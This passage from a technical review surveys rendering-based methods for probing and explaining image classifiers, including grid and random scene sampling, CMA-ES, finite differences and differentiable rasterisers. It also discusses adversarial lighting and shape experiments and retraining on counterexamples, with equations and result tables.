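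Zeid and Bender's poisoned datasets provide a third check, because the experimenters knew which false link the training data contained. When SCE-LITE-HQ was used to remove blond hair from images of women, it gave them male features, as expected if the classifier had learned the planted link. Zeid and Bender attribute the method's large gain on Camelyon17 to its generator's broad training data. A generator trained on the poisoned images would tend to learn the same false link as the classifier, making their effects harder to tell apart.

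Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, try to remove the problem at its source by searching among the classifier's own activations. In its second-to-last layer, the boundary between two classes is a flat surface, $w^{\top} a + b = 0$, where $a$ is the vector of activations, $w$ the difference between the two classes' weights and $b$ the difference between their biases. Their method moves the activations straight towards this surface and through it:

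$$a_k = a - 2k\,\frac{w^{\top}a + b}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

At $k = 0.5$ the two classes are equally likely, and at $k = 1$ their probabilities have swapped. This path depends only on the classifier's weights, not on an outside latent space.

Chowdhury and colleagues still have to train a generator to turn activations into pictures, and it has to fill in whatever the classifier discarded. When they trained it with an ordinary penalty on the distance between the original and counterfactual pictures, it began to produce adversarial examples. They replaced the penalty with one that makes distances between pictures follow the distances between activations. A generator's protection against adversarial edits therefore depends on how it is trained.

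## Testing scene parameters by rendering and searching

An ordinary renderer, which returns only an image, is enough to explain much of a vision model's behaviour. The experimenter builds a scene, varies one scene parameter while holding the others fixed, renders an image for each value and records the model's output. Because the experimenter chose the parameter, they know what changed in the scene, and no learned generator is involved in making the change. The method works on any model that takes an image, because it uses only the model's outputs.

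*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) turned this procedure into a reusable framework. The user supplies 3D models and surroundings and lists the parameters that may vary, and a search policy chooses which combinations to try. The framework renders each combination in Blender, a free rendering program, and runs the vision model on the resulting image. A dashboard shows where the model failed.

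### Trying every value on a grid

The simplest policy is a grid, which tries every combination of a few chosen values. Leclerc and colleagues used one to investigate why ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, recognised a coffee mug less often when the picture showed its inside. They suspected the reason was that mugs in the training photographs usually contain coffee. To test this, they filled the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee and rendered each mixture from viewpoints that showed the interior.

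The classifier's label stayed the same for all the liquids at only 20.7% of the viewpoints. The classifier was most likely to choose "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee, while water or milk shifted the labels towards "bucket", "cup" and "pill bottle". One person went from suspecting that the liquid mattered to obtaining this result in less than a day. However, ResNet-18 recognised this mug in only 13.4% of simple views on a white background, so its labels may have been unstable under any small change. Varying something irrelevant, such as the colour of the handle, would have shown how much of the effect was specific to the liquid.

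In another test, Leclerc and colleagues kept the shapes of eight objects and replaced their surfaces with seven kinds of animal skin. On images the classifier had labelled correctly before the change, accuracy fell by 90 to 95%, and the new labels usually matched the skin better than the shape.

Holding everything else fixed can be difficult. The 408 backgrounds in 3DB are panoramic photographs that also light the object, so changing the background changes the lighting too. *Frozen Scenes, Shifting Winners* (2026), which tests image-text models that score rendered 3D objects, has a similar problem. Across its eight lighting maps, brightness correlated with the average shift in score at 0.84, but the maps also differed in other ways. Background had the smallest effect, at about 10%, partly because it was completely hidden in 13% of the scenes viewed from above, so changing it left those images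 unchanged. It is therefore worth checking that changing a parameter altered the image before concluding that a model ignores it.

Controlled rendering can also reveal differences that an overall score hides. *AppCon-Bench* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026) tested 12 openly available vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. The models and human participants saw a rendered reference object and two candidates, and had to choose the candidate made of the same material as the reference. Between the reference and the candidates, either the shape or the lighting changed while the other stayed fixed. Overall, the best model, Qwen3.8-27B, was right in 77.0% of the trials and people in 80.2%. The model did better than people when only the lighting changed (79.9% against 77.3%), but worse when only the shape changed (74.1% against 83.1%). The model and the people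 saw the same trials, so the gap on shape isn't just because those trials were harder.

A sweep over one parameter can miss failures that depend on a combination of parameters. ResNet-18 usually recognised an orange at double zoom but failed at that zoom in one brightly lit mountain scene. Finding such a case takes a grid over both parameters, and a grid with $k$ values for each of $d$ parameters needs $k^d$ renders. With ten values each, two parameters need 100 renders and nine need a billion, which would take about three years at 0.1 seconds per render. A grid is therefore a good choice for one, two or perhaps three parameters.

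### Sampling scenes at random

With more parameters, the experimenter can sample scenes at random. Random sampling works well for estimating how often a model fails, because the precision of the estimate depends on the number of scenes, not the number of parameters.

*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested Inception-v3, then a widely used classifier, on rendered images of 30 objects, mostly vehicles and things found in the street. An object's pose has six parameters, three for position and three for rotation (yaw, pitch and roll). Alcorn and colleagues drew a million random poses per object under each of three lighting settings. Accuracy ranged from 0.29% for a jeep to 49.88% for an umbrella, with a median of 3.09% across the objects.

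The 3.09% figure depends heavily on the poses that Alcorn and colleagues allowed. They gave a bus lying on its roof the same weight as one standing on its wheels, and many of the objects were far from the camera. The same classifier was right 83.2% of the time on 36 ordinary views of each object. The low figure shows that Inception-v3 recognised these objects in only a small part of the pose space, but it can't be used to estimate how often the classifier would fail on photographs.

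They also tested one parameter at a time. For each object, they took 100 poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly and drew 100 new values for one parameter while holding the other five fixed.

| Parameter | Median failure rate (%) | Median smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42 | 2.0 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49 | 4.5 pixels |
| Depth | 81 | 5.4% of the object's area in the image |
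| Yaw | 69 | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83 | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81 | 9.17° |

These smallest changes are upper limits. A hundred random angles over a full turn lie 3.6 degrees apart on average, so an untested smaller rotation might also have caused an error.

Random samples can also show which parameters matter when all of them vary at once. Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026), in *MAPS*, used nine parameters for the camera, the lighting and the background colour. They rendered each object 5,000 times with Latin hypercube sampling, which divides every parameter's range into as many slices as there are samples and uses each slice once. This covers each range more evenly than independent random draws. For every picture they computed the margin

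$$y_c(\theta) = z_c(\theta) - \max_{i\neq c} z_i(\theta)$$

where $z_c$ is the logit of the correct class $c$ and the other term is the highest logit among the wrong classes. The margin is positive exactly when the classifier is right. They then fitted regression models that predict the margin from the nine parameters.

In all 20 classifiers, camera distance and elevation were among the three strongest predictors of the margin. The margin fell steadily as distance increased. It also fell at both very low and very high elevations, and a straight line fitted to such a curve can be nearly flat even when the parameter matters a lot. ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet were about equally accurate, but the regressions showed that they differed clearly in their sensitivity to background saturation and lamp power. All 20 are standard ImageNet classifiers, so the ranking of parameters may not hold for current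 vision-language models.

Random sampling is also a reasonable way to find individual failures if they are common. If a fraction $q$ of the scenes cause an error, finding one takes $1/q$ renders on average. This was barely more than one render for Inception-v3 on the random poses, but it would be a million if only one scene in a million caused an error.

### Evolutionary search

Failures that are rare or close to a particular scene call for a search that learns from earlier renders. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, used CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that adapts the shape of its search as it goes:

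1. It draws a group of candidate scenes from a normal distribution centred on the current scene.
2. It renders each candidate and records the classifier's probability for the correct class.
3. If the classifier mislabels a candidate, the search ends.
4. Otherwise, it moves the centre towards the candidates with the lowest probabilities and stretches the distribution in the directions where it found them.
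5. It repeats these steps, in this experiment for at most 15 rounds.

The algorithm uses only the ranking of the candidates, so it doesn't need the classifier's output to change smoothly with the scene.

Each scene had one object, one camera and one to four lamps. The camera had ten parameters: three for its position, three for the point it faced, three for which way was up and one for its field of view. Each lamp had eleven: three for position, three for aim, two for size and three for colour. A scene with $n$ lamps had $11n + 10$ parameters, or 54 with four lamps. Madan and colleagues trained their own classifiers on about half a million pictures of such scenes, so they knew exactly which ranges of camera and lamp settings the training had covered. They searched only within those ranges.

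The search over camera parameters found an error in 71% of the scenes that a ResNet-18 had labelled correctly, and the search over lamps found one in 42%. The camera parameters had moved by an average of 1.83% of their range, and the lamp parameters by 6.52%. For a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, the success rates were 85% for the camera and 65% for the lamps.

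The high success rates are less surprising given that the ResNet-18 mislabelled 25% of randomly drawn test scenes and the transformer 42%, so there were errors to find in most places. The errors' closeness to correctly labelled scenes is more informative. But each search explains the classifier's behaviour only around one scene, and Madan and colleagues found no clear pattern that would give a general rule when they plotted the errors against the camera parameters.

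Galella and colleagues used CMA-ES for the opposite purpose, to find a scene in which a classifier recognises an object. If no camera position or lighting works, the 3D model may be faulty. The search succeeded for all but five of their 2,618 objects. Those five were mostly long, thin objects, such as a train, that filled too few pixels, and moving the camera closer solved the problem.

Evolutionary search suits problems with up to a few dozen parameters. Standard CMA-ES stores a covariance matrix with $d(d+1)/2$ distinct entries for $d$ parameters. A scene with four lamps needs 1,485 entries, while the 48,000 coordinates of a detailed mesh need over a billion.

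### Estimating a gradient by finite differences

The method of changing each parameter slightly and rendering again is called finite differences. For a small step $h$ in parameter $i$, the estimate is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta_i} \approx \frac{F(R(\theta + h e_i)) - F(R(\theta))}{h}$$

As before, $e_i$ picks out a single parameter. A central difference uses one render on each side of the current scene instead. It takes about twice as many renders, but where $F$ changes smoothly, its error shrinks with $h^2$ rather than $h$.

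Alcorn and colleagues used central differences with $h = 0.001$ to search for poses that would make Inception-v3 predict a chosen wrong label. They stored each of the three angles as a cosine and a sine to avoid a jump between 360 and 0 degrees, which brought the number of parameters to nine. They compared central differences with random search and with gradients from an early differentiable rasteriser, running each method for 100 steps from a promising random pose. The median rates of reaching the chosen label, over objects and labels, were 92% for central differences, 78% for random search and 32% for the differentiable rasteriser.

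Each method runs for the same number of steps, which favours finite differences in one respect because it uses more renders per step than random search. A central difference in nine parameters takes 18 renders, so 100 steps take 1,800 renders, while 100 steps of random search take 100.

The differentiable rasteriser's low score is also hard to interpret. Its pictures were of lower quality, and Alcorn and colleagues had to match its lighting by eye and divide the objects into about 15 times as many triangles. They say its score isn't directly comparable with the others. However, they report that finite differences also worked better than its approximate gradients in preliminary tests with the rasteriser's own pictures, which suggests that those gradients were at least part of the problem. These results come from one early renderer, so they provide little evidence about how well accurate gradients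 would work.

A year earlier, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, had needed two renderers because their differentiable one couldn't move or rotate an object. It handled only lighting, material and surface normals, the directions in which the surface faces at each pixel. They looked for changes that would make a classifier err while barely altering the image. The percentages of successful attacks on 233 images were:

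| What the attack changed | AlexNet | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Surface normals | 89.3 | 88.4 |
| Lighting | 29.6 | 14.2 |
| Material | 18.9 | 3.4 |
| Normals, lighting and material together | 94.4 | 94.9 |

The surface normals stand out because there are so many of them. With two angles for each of 448 by 448 pixels, the attack could adjust about 400,000 numbers almost independently, much like an attack on pixels. The adjusted normals also don't have to describe a surface that could exist. Lighting and material affect many pixels at once, so it is much harder to change them without anyone noticing.

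Zeng and colleagues used Blender with finite differences for position and rotation. Their scenes had 14 parameters: five for lighting and three each for position, rotation and colour. The attack succeeded on 14 of 102 images for AlexNet and 6 for ResNet-34, while changing pixels succeeded on 99 and 102, respectively. The failed searches don't show whether the classifiers tolerated small physical changes or the search missed scenes that would have fooled them.

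The few successes were easy to analyse, however, because the scene changes could be switched on and off in groups, unlike those in a pixel attack. Zeng and colleagues divided the 14 changes into four groups and applied all 16 combinations. In one case, rotation alone had little effect, but adding it to the change in colour caused a drop of 26%.

### The cost of many parameters

For 14 parameters, a gradient takes 15 renders, one of the current scene and one for each parameter, which is easily affordable. But a chair with 16,000 vertices has 48,000 position coordinates, so a single gradient takes 48,001 renders. At an assumed 0.1 seconds per render,

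$$48{,}001 \times 0.1\ \text{s} \approx 4{,}800\ \text{s} = 80\ \text{minutes}$$

and a search with 500 steps takes about 28 days. Central differences would double this. The renders can run in parallel, so a hundred machines could finish in about seven hours, but that is still a lot of computation to explain one picture.

Zeng and colleagues reduced the computation in each step by updating only a random subset of the parameters, though the search may then need more steps. The experimenter could also describe the shape with fewer numbers, such as the height of the seat and the thickness of the legs. That makes finite differences practical again, but the explanation can only involve properties that someone thought to include.

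### Noise in the difference

Path tracing adds another problem, because its noise makes two renders of the same scene differ slightly. With $N$ random light paths per pixel, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, the variance of a pixel is $\sigma^2/N$. If the two renders use independent paths, their variances add, and dividing by $h$ divides the variance by $h^2$:

$$\operatorname{Var}\left[\frac{Y(\theta+h)-Y(\theta)}{h}\right] = \frac{2\sigma^2}{N h^2}$$

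With $\sigma = 0.2$, $N = 64$ and $h = 0.01$, the variance is 0.08/0.0064 = 12.5, so the standard deviation is about 3.5. In the two-pixel example earlier, the seat brightened by 0.8 per unit of lamp power, and noise of this size would hide such a derivative. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 would take 80,000 paths per pixel. Increasing $h$ to 0.1 instead would reduce it to about 0.35, but the result would be an average slope over a wider range of scenes. The fast renderer in Alcorn and colleagues' experiments was a rasteriser, which traces no random paths, so it could use a very small $h$ without this noise.

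A better remedy is to use the same random numbers in both renders, usually by giving the renderer the same seed. The paths then match, and most of the noise cancels when the program subtracts one image from the other. If $\rho$ is the correlation between matching paths, the variance becomes

$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{N h^2}$$

With $\rho = 0.99$, the standard deviation falls from 3.5 to 0.35. For some parameters the improvement is much greater. If a single lamp of power $\theta$ lights the scene, the light that path $k$ carries is $\theta g_k$, where $g_k$ depends only on the route. With shared random numbers, the difference quotient for that path is

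$$\frac{(\theta+h)g_k - \theta g_k}{h} = g_k$$

and $h$ cancels. If $g_k$ has a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 64 paths has one of 0.2/8 = 0.025, about 140 times smaller than with independent renders.

Sharing random numbers helps less when a parameter moves an object's outline. Most paths then change only slightly, but a few hit the object in one render and miss it in the other. Suppose a path switches like this with probability $ch$, and its brightness then changes by $\Delta$. These switches contribute $c\Delta$ to the derivative, with a variance of about

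$$\frac{c\,\Delta^2}{N h}$$

which still grows as $h$ shrinks. With $c = 1$, $\Delta = 0.5$ and the same $N$ and $h$ as before, the contribution is 0.5 and its standard deviation about 0.6. Only one path in a hundred switches, so in more than half of all attempts none of the 64 paths does, and the estimate misses the effect of the moving outline entirely.

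## Getting gradients from fast approximate renderers

A differentiable renderer replaces the 48,001 renders of the finite-difference example with one render and one backward pass. A rasteriser is a natural starting point because it is fast and most of its steps are simple arithmetic, so the software that differentiates neural networks can be applied to its code too. The resulting derivatives are correct for colours, materials and lamp brightness, but when a parameter moves an outline, they omit the effect of that movement.

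### Why the derivative vanishes at an outline

Take a single pixel of width 1, with the edge of an object crossing it at position $t$. The brightness is 0.9 to the left of the edge and 0.1 to the right. The pixel's value is the average over its width:

$$I(t) = 0.9\,t + 0.1\,(1-t) = 0.1 + 0.8\,t$$

The true derivative is therefore 0.8. If the object grows a little to the right, the pixel gets brighter.

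A renderer approximates this average by sampling the brightness at one or more points. At a point $x$ the brightness is 0.9 if $x < t$ and 0.1 if $x > t$, so a tiny movement of the edge leaves it unchanged, and its derivative with respect to $t$ is 0. Averaging more samples makes the image more accurate, but the derivative of the average is still 0.

*GenDR* (2022) points out that conventional renderers are already differentiable almost everywhere, but that their gradients aren't necessarily meaningful. The user gets no error message when they aren't. Kato and colleagues give the example of a white triangle next to two black ones. Moving a corner of the white triangle can turn a pixel from white to black, yet the derivative of every pixel with respect to every corner is zero. Someone who used such a renderer to explain a classifier would conclude that the triangle's shape doesn't matter.

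This problem doesn't affect lamp brightness. If a lamp of power $p$ lights both sides of the edge, the pixel's value is $p(0.1 + 0.8t)$. The derivative with respect to $p$ is 0.9 at some sample points and 0.1 at others, and their average approaches the correct value, $0.1 + 0.8t$. The problem only affects parameters that move an edge where brightness jumps, mainly shape, position and camera angle.

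### Four ways to repair it

Loper and Black (2014), in *OpenDR*, keep the ordinary image and approximate its derivatives. They use the chain rule to separate the effect of a vertex on its position in the image, which has an exact derivative, from the effect of that movement on the pixels. For the second part they compare neighbouring pixels. If a surface slides one pixel to the right, each pixel takes the value of its left neighbour. With $u$ for the surface's horizontal position and $I_k$ for the value of pixel $k$, this suggests

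$$\frac{\partial I_k}{\partial u} \approx \frac{I_{k-1} - I_{k+1}}{2}$$

In the one-pixel example, with neighbours of 0.9 and 0.1, the result is 0.4, which has the correct sign but half the correct magnitude.

To estimate the gradient at an object's outline, Loper and Black use the pixel just outside the object in place of the surface hidden behind it. This works when the background is a plain wall, but a striped wall may be dark behind the object where the neighbouring pixel is bright. They accept this error because the change at an outline is almost always much larger than the variation in the background, so the estimated gradient still points an optimiser in a useful direction.

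OpenDR uses local pixel differences, so pixels further from an outline contribute nothing to its gradient. *Neural 3D Mesh Renderer* (Kato, Ushiku and Harada, 2017) lets distant pixels contribute too. When a pixel's centre lies outside a triangle, the method finds the distance $\delta^x$ that a corner would have to move for the triangle's edge to reach that centre, and the change $\delta^I$ in the pixel's brightness that would result. It then replaces the sudden jump in brightness with a straight ramp of slope $\delta^I/\delta^x$.

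With the edge at $t = 0.3$ and the pixel's centre at 0.5, the slope is 0.8/0.2 = 4, five times the true derivative. With the edge at 0.49, the slope is 80. An edge five pixels away gets a slope of 0.16, although moving it slightly wouldn't change this pixel.

The substitute gradient also depends on what the user is trying to achieve. Let $\delta^P$ be the derivative of the loss, the quantity the search is lowering, with respect to the pixel. Then

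$$\frac{\partial I}{\partial x} = \begin{cases} \delta^I / \delta^x & \text{if } \delta^P \delta^I < 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If a brighter pixel would help the search, the derivative is 4. If a darker one would help, the derivative is 0, because moving the edge towards this pixel can't darken it. This works for a search, but it makes the gradient hard to interpret as an explanation. When the user switches from raising a classifier's score to lowering it, a real derivative changes only its sign, whereas this one can give a different list of important vertices.

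Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Soft Rasterizer*, change the image instead. Every triangle gets a soft border, and its coverage of pixel $i$ is

$$D_j^i = \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\delta_j^i\, \frac{d^2(i,j)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $d(i,j)$ is the distance from the pixel to the nearest edge of triangle $j$, and $\delta_j^i$ is +1 inside the triangle and −1 outside. The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so coverage is 0.5 on the edge, close to 1 deep inside and close to 0 far away. The setting $\sigma$ controls the blur. An object's silhouette combines the coverage of all its triangles, $1 - \prod_j (1 - D_j^i)$, which is the probability that at least one of them covers the pixel.

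For colours, the pixel takes a weighted average over all the triangles and the background. The weight of triangle $j$ is

$$w_j^i = \frac{D_j^i \exp(z_j^i/\gamma)}{\sum_k D_k^i \exp(z_k^i/\gamma) + \exp(\epsilon/\gamma)}$$

Here $z$ is larger for triangles closer to the camera, $\gamma$ sets how strongly the nearest triangle dominates, and the term with the small constant $\epsilon$ belongs to the background. Hidden triangles keep a small weight, so they also get a gradient, which OpenDR and the Neural Mesh Renderer cannot give them. An optimiser can therefore bring a hidden chair leg into view.

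These derivatives are correct for the blurred image, but they depend on how much blur the user chooses. With the edge at $t = 0.3$ and the coverage formula mixing the two brightnesses, the derivative is 0.57 for $\sigma = 0.01$, 0.77 for $\sigma = 0.1$ and 0.08 for $\sigma = 1$, where $\sigma$ is in squared pixel widths. The classifier also receives a different image, with soft outlines and slightly transparent surfaces. If it is sensitive to blur, the explanation will partly reflect that sensitivity.

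*Accelerating 3D Deep Learning with PyTorch3D* (2020) describes a library that separates the step that selects the triangles for each pixel from the step that computes colours, so users can replace the lighting model without rewriting the rest.

Nvdiffrast, a rasteriser that Nvidia researchers released in 2020, gets closest to the true derivative. It renders a sharp image and then smooths only the outlines, a step called antialiasing. Where two neighbouring pixels show different surfaces, the program finds the point at which the outline crosses the line between their centres. Let $s$ be the distance from the centre of the foreground pixel to that point, with $A$ for the foreground colour and $B$ for the background colour. If $s$ is more than 0.5, the object spills into the neighbouring pixel, whose new value is

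$$I = (s - 0.5)\,A + (1.5 - s)\,B$$

If $s$ is less than 0.5, the background spills into the foreground pixel in the same way. Because $s$ depends smoothly on the vertices, the blend has a derivative. In the one-pixel example with $t = 0.3$, the left neighbour's centre is at −0.5, so $s = 0.8$ and the value is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. This equals the true average, and the derivative is exactly 0.8.

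The result is exact only for long vertical or horizontal edges, and approximate for slanted edges and corners. A triangle thin enough to fall between pixel centres gets no gradient because the rasteriser assigns it no pixels.

| Method | What it alters | Derivative in the example at $t = 0.3$ (true value 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain differentiation of the code | Nothing | 0 |
| OpenDR | The derivative | 0.4 |
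| Neural Mesh Renderer | The derivative | 4 or 0, depending on the goal |
| Soft Rasterizer | The image | 0.08 to 0.77 for the three blur settings above |
| nvdiffrast | The image, at outlines only | 0.8 |

An optimiser can use gradients from any of the last four rows, because it mostly needs a useful direction. An explanation that ranks parameters by gradient size also needs the relative sizes to be accurate. If the gradient is wrong by a factor of five at one outline and a factor of a half at another, the ranking can easily reverse.

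### What happens to the light

Even with its outlines repaired, a basic rasteriser shades each point as if nothing else were in the scene, so its images lack cast shadows, reflections of other objects and light bounced off walls.

The original Neural Mesh Renderer uses an especially simple lighting model, which multiplies each surface colour by $l^a + (\mathbf{n}^d \cdot \mathbf{n})\,l^d$. Here $l^a$ is the strength of a uniform background light, $l^d$ is the strength of a single distant lamp, $\mathbf{n}^d$ is the lamp's direction and $\mathbf{n}$ is the surface normal. OpenDR supports point lamps and smooth surrounding light but no light reflected between surfaces. Soft Rasterizer and nvdiffrast leave the choice of lighting formula to the user. A programmer can add shadows to a rasteriser with extra rendering passes, but the edge of a shadow is another jump in brightness, and its derivative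 is lost in the same way.

DIB-R++, published in 2021, is a compromise between a rasteriser and a ray tracer. It builds on DIB-R, which, according to Kato and colleagues, treats object and background pixels differently. Pixels covered by an object get exact derivatives of the colour blended from the triangle's corners, so the object stays sharp. Background pixels get a soft coverage value, much as in Soft Rasterizer, so they can still provide gradients for adjusting the object's outline.

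DIB-R++ still uses a rasteriser to find the visible surface at each pixel, then computes its colour with physically based shading. Each material has a base colour, a roughness and a metallic value, and the light comes from an image of the surroundings wrapped around the scene. The program can estimate the reflected light by sampling directions, as a path tracer does for one bounce. It can also describe both the light and the reflection as sums of smooth bumps on a sphere, which lets it calculate the reflected light with a formula. The formula is fast and free of noise, but a few smooth bumps can't represent a sharp mirror image.

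With DIB-R++, a user can test whether a classifier's score depends on the roughness of a car's paint, which isn't possible with a matte lighting model. However, the light still bounces only once, from the surroundings to the car to the camera. The car therefore reflects the road beside it only if the road is in the picture of the surroundings, and the road in that picture won't move when the user changes the scene.

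### Changing the light until the classifier errs

Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, used gradients from a rasteriser to find lighting and shapes that fool a classifier. They made the lighting simple enough to differentiate by hand, with five assumptions:

- All surfaces are matte and reflect light equally in every direction.
- Light travels straight from its source to the surface and then to the camera, so there are no shadows or reflections between objects.
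- The light sources are far away, so every point of the object receives the same light.
- The texture is constant within each triangle.
- Small changes in shape don't alter which surface is visible at a pixel.

The last assumption leaves the one-pixel problem unsolved. Under this assumption, moving a vertex changes the image only by tilting the triangles around it, which makes them lighter or darker, and the object's outline stays fixed. The shape gradients therefore can't show whether a classifier depends on the outline.

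They describe the light with spherical harmonics, a set of standard patterns on a sphere that runs from uniform brightness ($l = 0$) through a single bright side ($l = 1$) to finer and finer patches. The colour of a surface with reflectance $\rho$ and direction $\mathbf{n}$ is then a weighted sum:

$$I = \rho \sum_{l=0}^{6} \sum_{m=-l}^{l} k_l\, U_{l,m}\, Y_l^m(\mathbf{n})$$

$Y_l^m$ is a pattern, $U_{l,m}$ is the amount of that pattern in the light, and $k_l$ is a constant that describes how a matte surface averages light from different directions. There are 49 patterns and three colour channels, which makes 147 lighting parameters. The sum is linear in $U$, so its derivative with respect to $U_{l,m}$ is $\rho\,k_l\,Y_l^m(\mathbf{n})$.

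Many of these parameters hardly matter. In the formula from Liu, Tao and colleagues, $k_l$ is about 3.14, 2.09, 0.79, 0, −0.13, 0 and 0.05 for $l = 0$ to 6. There are 7 patterns for $l = 3$ and 11 for $l = 5$, each with three parameters, so 54 of the 147 parameters have no effect on the image. Their gradient is zero for every classifier because of how matte surfaces reflect light, so an explanation that listed them as unimportant to a particular model would tell us nothing about that model.

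The search used gradient descent to adjust the 147 numbers so that the correct label became less likely. The classifier was ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50. It had labelled a rendered T-shirt correctly with 86% confidence, but under the changed light its top label was "miniskirt" at 28%, with "T-shirt" second at 21%. A search usually took fewer than ten steps and finished in a few seconds. The program could handle more than 100,000 parameters, while OpenDR ran out of memory above 3,500.

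The shape experiments used meshes divided finely enough to have over 10,000 vertices. Moving the vertices slightly changed the classifier's label for a banana from "banana" at 99% confidence to "slug" at 91%. The search could also use different target labels for different viewpoints, and it produced a jaguar that the classifier labelled a cat from one viewpoint and a dog from another.

Lighting and shape behaved very differently when the camera moved. Liu, Tao and colleagues took 500 viewpoints from which the classifier was right, ran the search on a few of them and tested the result on the others:

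| Viewpoints used in the search | Errors from new viewpoints, lighting (%) | Errors from new viewpoints, shape (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 64.2 | 3.6 |

The lighting changes show something fairly general about how the classifier responds to this object, but the shape changes explain almost nothing beyond the picture used to find them. As in Zeng and colleagues' attack on surface normals, the search can shade the surface almost piece by piece, so the resulting physical description has little physical meaning. Both kinds of change still carried over to other networks. Of 5,000 examples found with a ResNet, the lighting changes fooled four other classifiers between 43.5% and 81.2% of the time, and the shape changes between 40.1% and 71.1%.

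Liu, Tao and colleagues also replaced the 147 lighting coefficients with a daylight model that has three parameters, two for the sun's direction and one for the haziness of the air. They applied the chain rule again to get from gradients for the lighting coefficients to gradients for these three parameters. The search still found lighting that fooled the classifier, but they report that having so few parameters made this harder. They give no success rate, so the size of the effect is unclear.

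I think the harder search is often worth it. Someone can use a camera to check whether the classifier fails when the sun is low and the air is hazy, but they can't do that with a list of 147 coefficients, much of which may describe light that never occurs outdoors. A low success rate is also informative, since it suggests that ordinary daylight rarely causes this type of error.

They did check some of their results with a camera. They added 100 rendered images of oranges to CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, so that the renders made up about 0.17% of the training set. They trained a classifier on this set and tested it on 500 real photographs of oranges under patterned light from a projector. Average accuracy over five training runs was 4.6% without the rendered images, 40.4% with oranges rendered under random light and 65.8% with oranges rendered under light chosen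 using gradients. Accuracy on the ordinary test images stayed at about 77% in all three cases.

More than half of the improvement came from just adding rendered oranges. The further 25 points came from using gradients to choose the lighting, which is good evidence that a simplified lighting model can find weaknesses that exist in real photographs. Oranges are a favourable case, however, because they are round, fairly matte and hardly cast shadows on themselves.

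### Retraining on the failures

In *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) used gradients to find semantic counterexamples, which are slightly changed scenes that a classifier gets wrong, and tested what happens when the classifier learns from them. For image classifiers, the gradients came from Redner, a differentiable ray tracer, so these results don't depend on a rasteriser's approximations. The search methods would work with either kind of renderer.

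The experiments used rendered objects from 12 categories, such as aeroplanes, buses and helmets, and varied the viewing angle and the vertex positions. The classifier was VGG-16, an older network. The experiments compared three gradient searches of five steps each with two ways of sampling rotations, random draws and Halton sampling, which spreads its samples more evenly. For each object, each sampling method drew five rotations and kept one that fooled the classifier, if any did.

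| How the scene was changed | Accuracy of VGG-16 (%) |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 98.6 |
| Gradient search with a penalty on the size of the change | 48.5 |
| Gradient search with fixed steps | 52.9 |
| Gradient search within fixed limits | 65.7 |
| Random rotations, up to 43° | 58.2 |
| Halton rotations, up to 43° | 27.4 |
| Random rotations, up to 17° | 83.0 |
| Halton rotations, up to 17° | 75.7 |

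Halton sampling over the wide range did more damage than any of the three gradient searches, but random sampling over the same range did less damage than two of them. Jain and colleagues call sampling inefficient because it needs five renders per object, but their gradient searches also take five steps, each with a backward pass. With so few pose parameters, an ordinary renderer and a few samples can be enough, as in the earlier experiments with poses.

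In the search with a size penalty, changing the vertices alone left accuracy at 89.2%, while changing the viewing angle alone lowered it to 54.3%. Changing the lighting had no effect. This seems to contradict the results of Liu, Tao and colleagues, but the classifiers had very different tasks. A network that distinguishes only 12 categories of object can rely on the outline, whereas ResNet-101 had to choose among 1,000 categories, many of them similar. A finding about whether lighting matters therefore applies only to the model and scenes tested.

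Most of the changes didn't confuse people. In a survey, 30 participants named the objects in the counterexamples correctly 98% of the time and rated the realism of the changes 6.35 out of 10 on average.

Jain and colleagues retrained the classifier after replacing half of its training images with counterexamples. VGG-16's accuracy on counterexamples made against the original network rose from 48.5–65.7% to 90.7–95.9%, and its accuracy on unchanged images fell by less than one percentage point. The network might have learned to handle only those particular weaknesses, so they searched for new counterexamples against the retrained networks. Accuracy on these was 79.7–91.8%, so retraining had removed much of the weakness. This suggests that the original training images lacked certain viewing angles.

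The results for ResNet-50 are less convincing. After retraining, its accuracy on new counterexamples ranged from 33.1% to 86.2%, depending on the searches used for training and testing. The original network had scored between 46.9% and 69.8% on counterexamples made against it, so retraining seems to have lowered accuracy in at least one combination. The paper also reports identical baselines for this test and for VGG-16, which is probably a copying error and makes the exact change impossible to determine.

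Their experiments with SqueezeDet, a network that finds cars in street scenes, show that testing parameters separately can be misleading. Its average precision, a score that combines missed cars with false alarms, was 99.4% before any changes. Changing the cars' position, rotation or shape alone left it above 98%, but changing all three together lowered it to 65.9%. The renderer was partly a neural network, and people rated its pictures as less realistic, so some of the drop may come from poor image quality.

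Later work has concentrated on parameters other than lighting. In *RenderBender*, Hull, Wang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 28 papers related to attacks that use differentiable renderers. They counted 15 that changed textures, seven that changed shapes, five that changed poses and only two that changed lighting. They attribute the neglect of lighting to a lack of tools for controlling light realistically across a whole scene.

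### When a rasteriser is enough

The gradient's required accuracy depends on what the explanation claims. If the claim is that a changed scene fools the classifier, an inaccurate gradient only slows the search, because the user can render the final scene with a better program and run the classifier again. A claim that the score depends more on the seat than on the legs needs a more accurate gradient, since errors in the gradient become errors in the explanation. For shapes, this accuracy requires antialiasing like nvdiffrast's or the exact boundary derivatives that some ray tracers compute.

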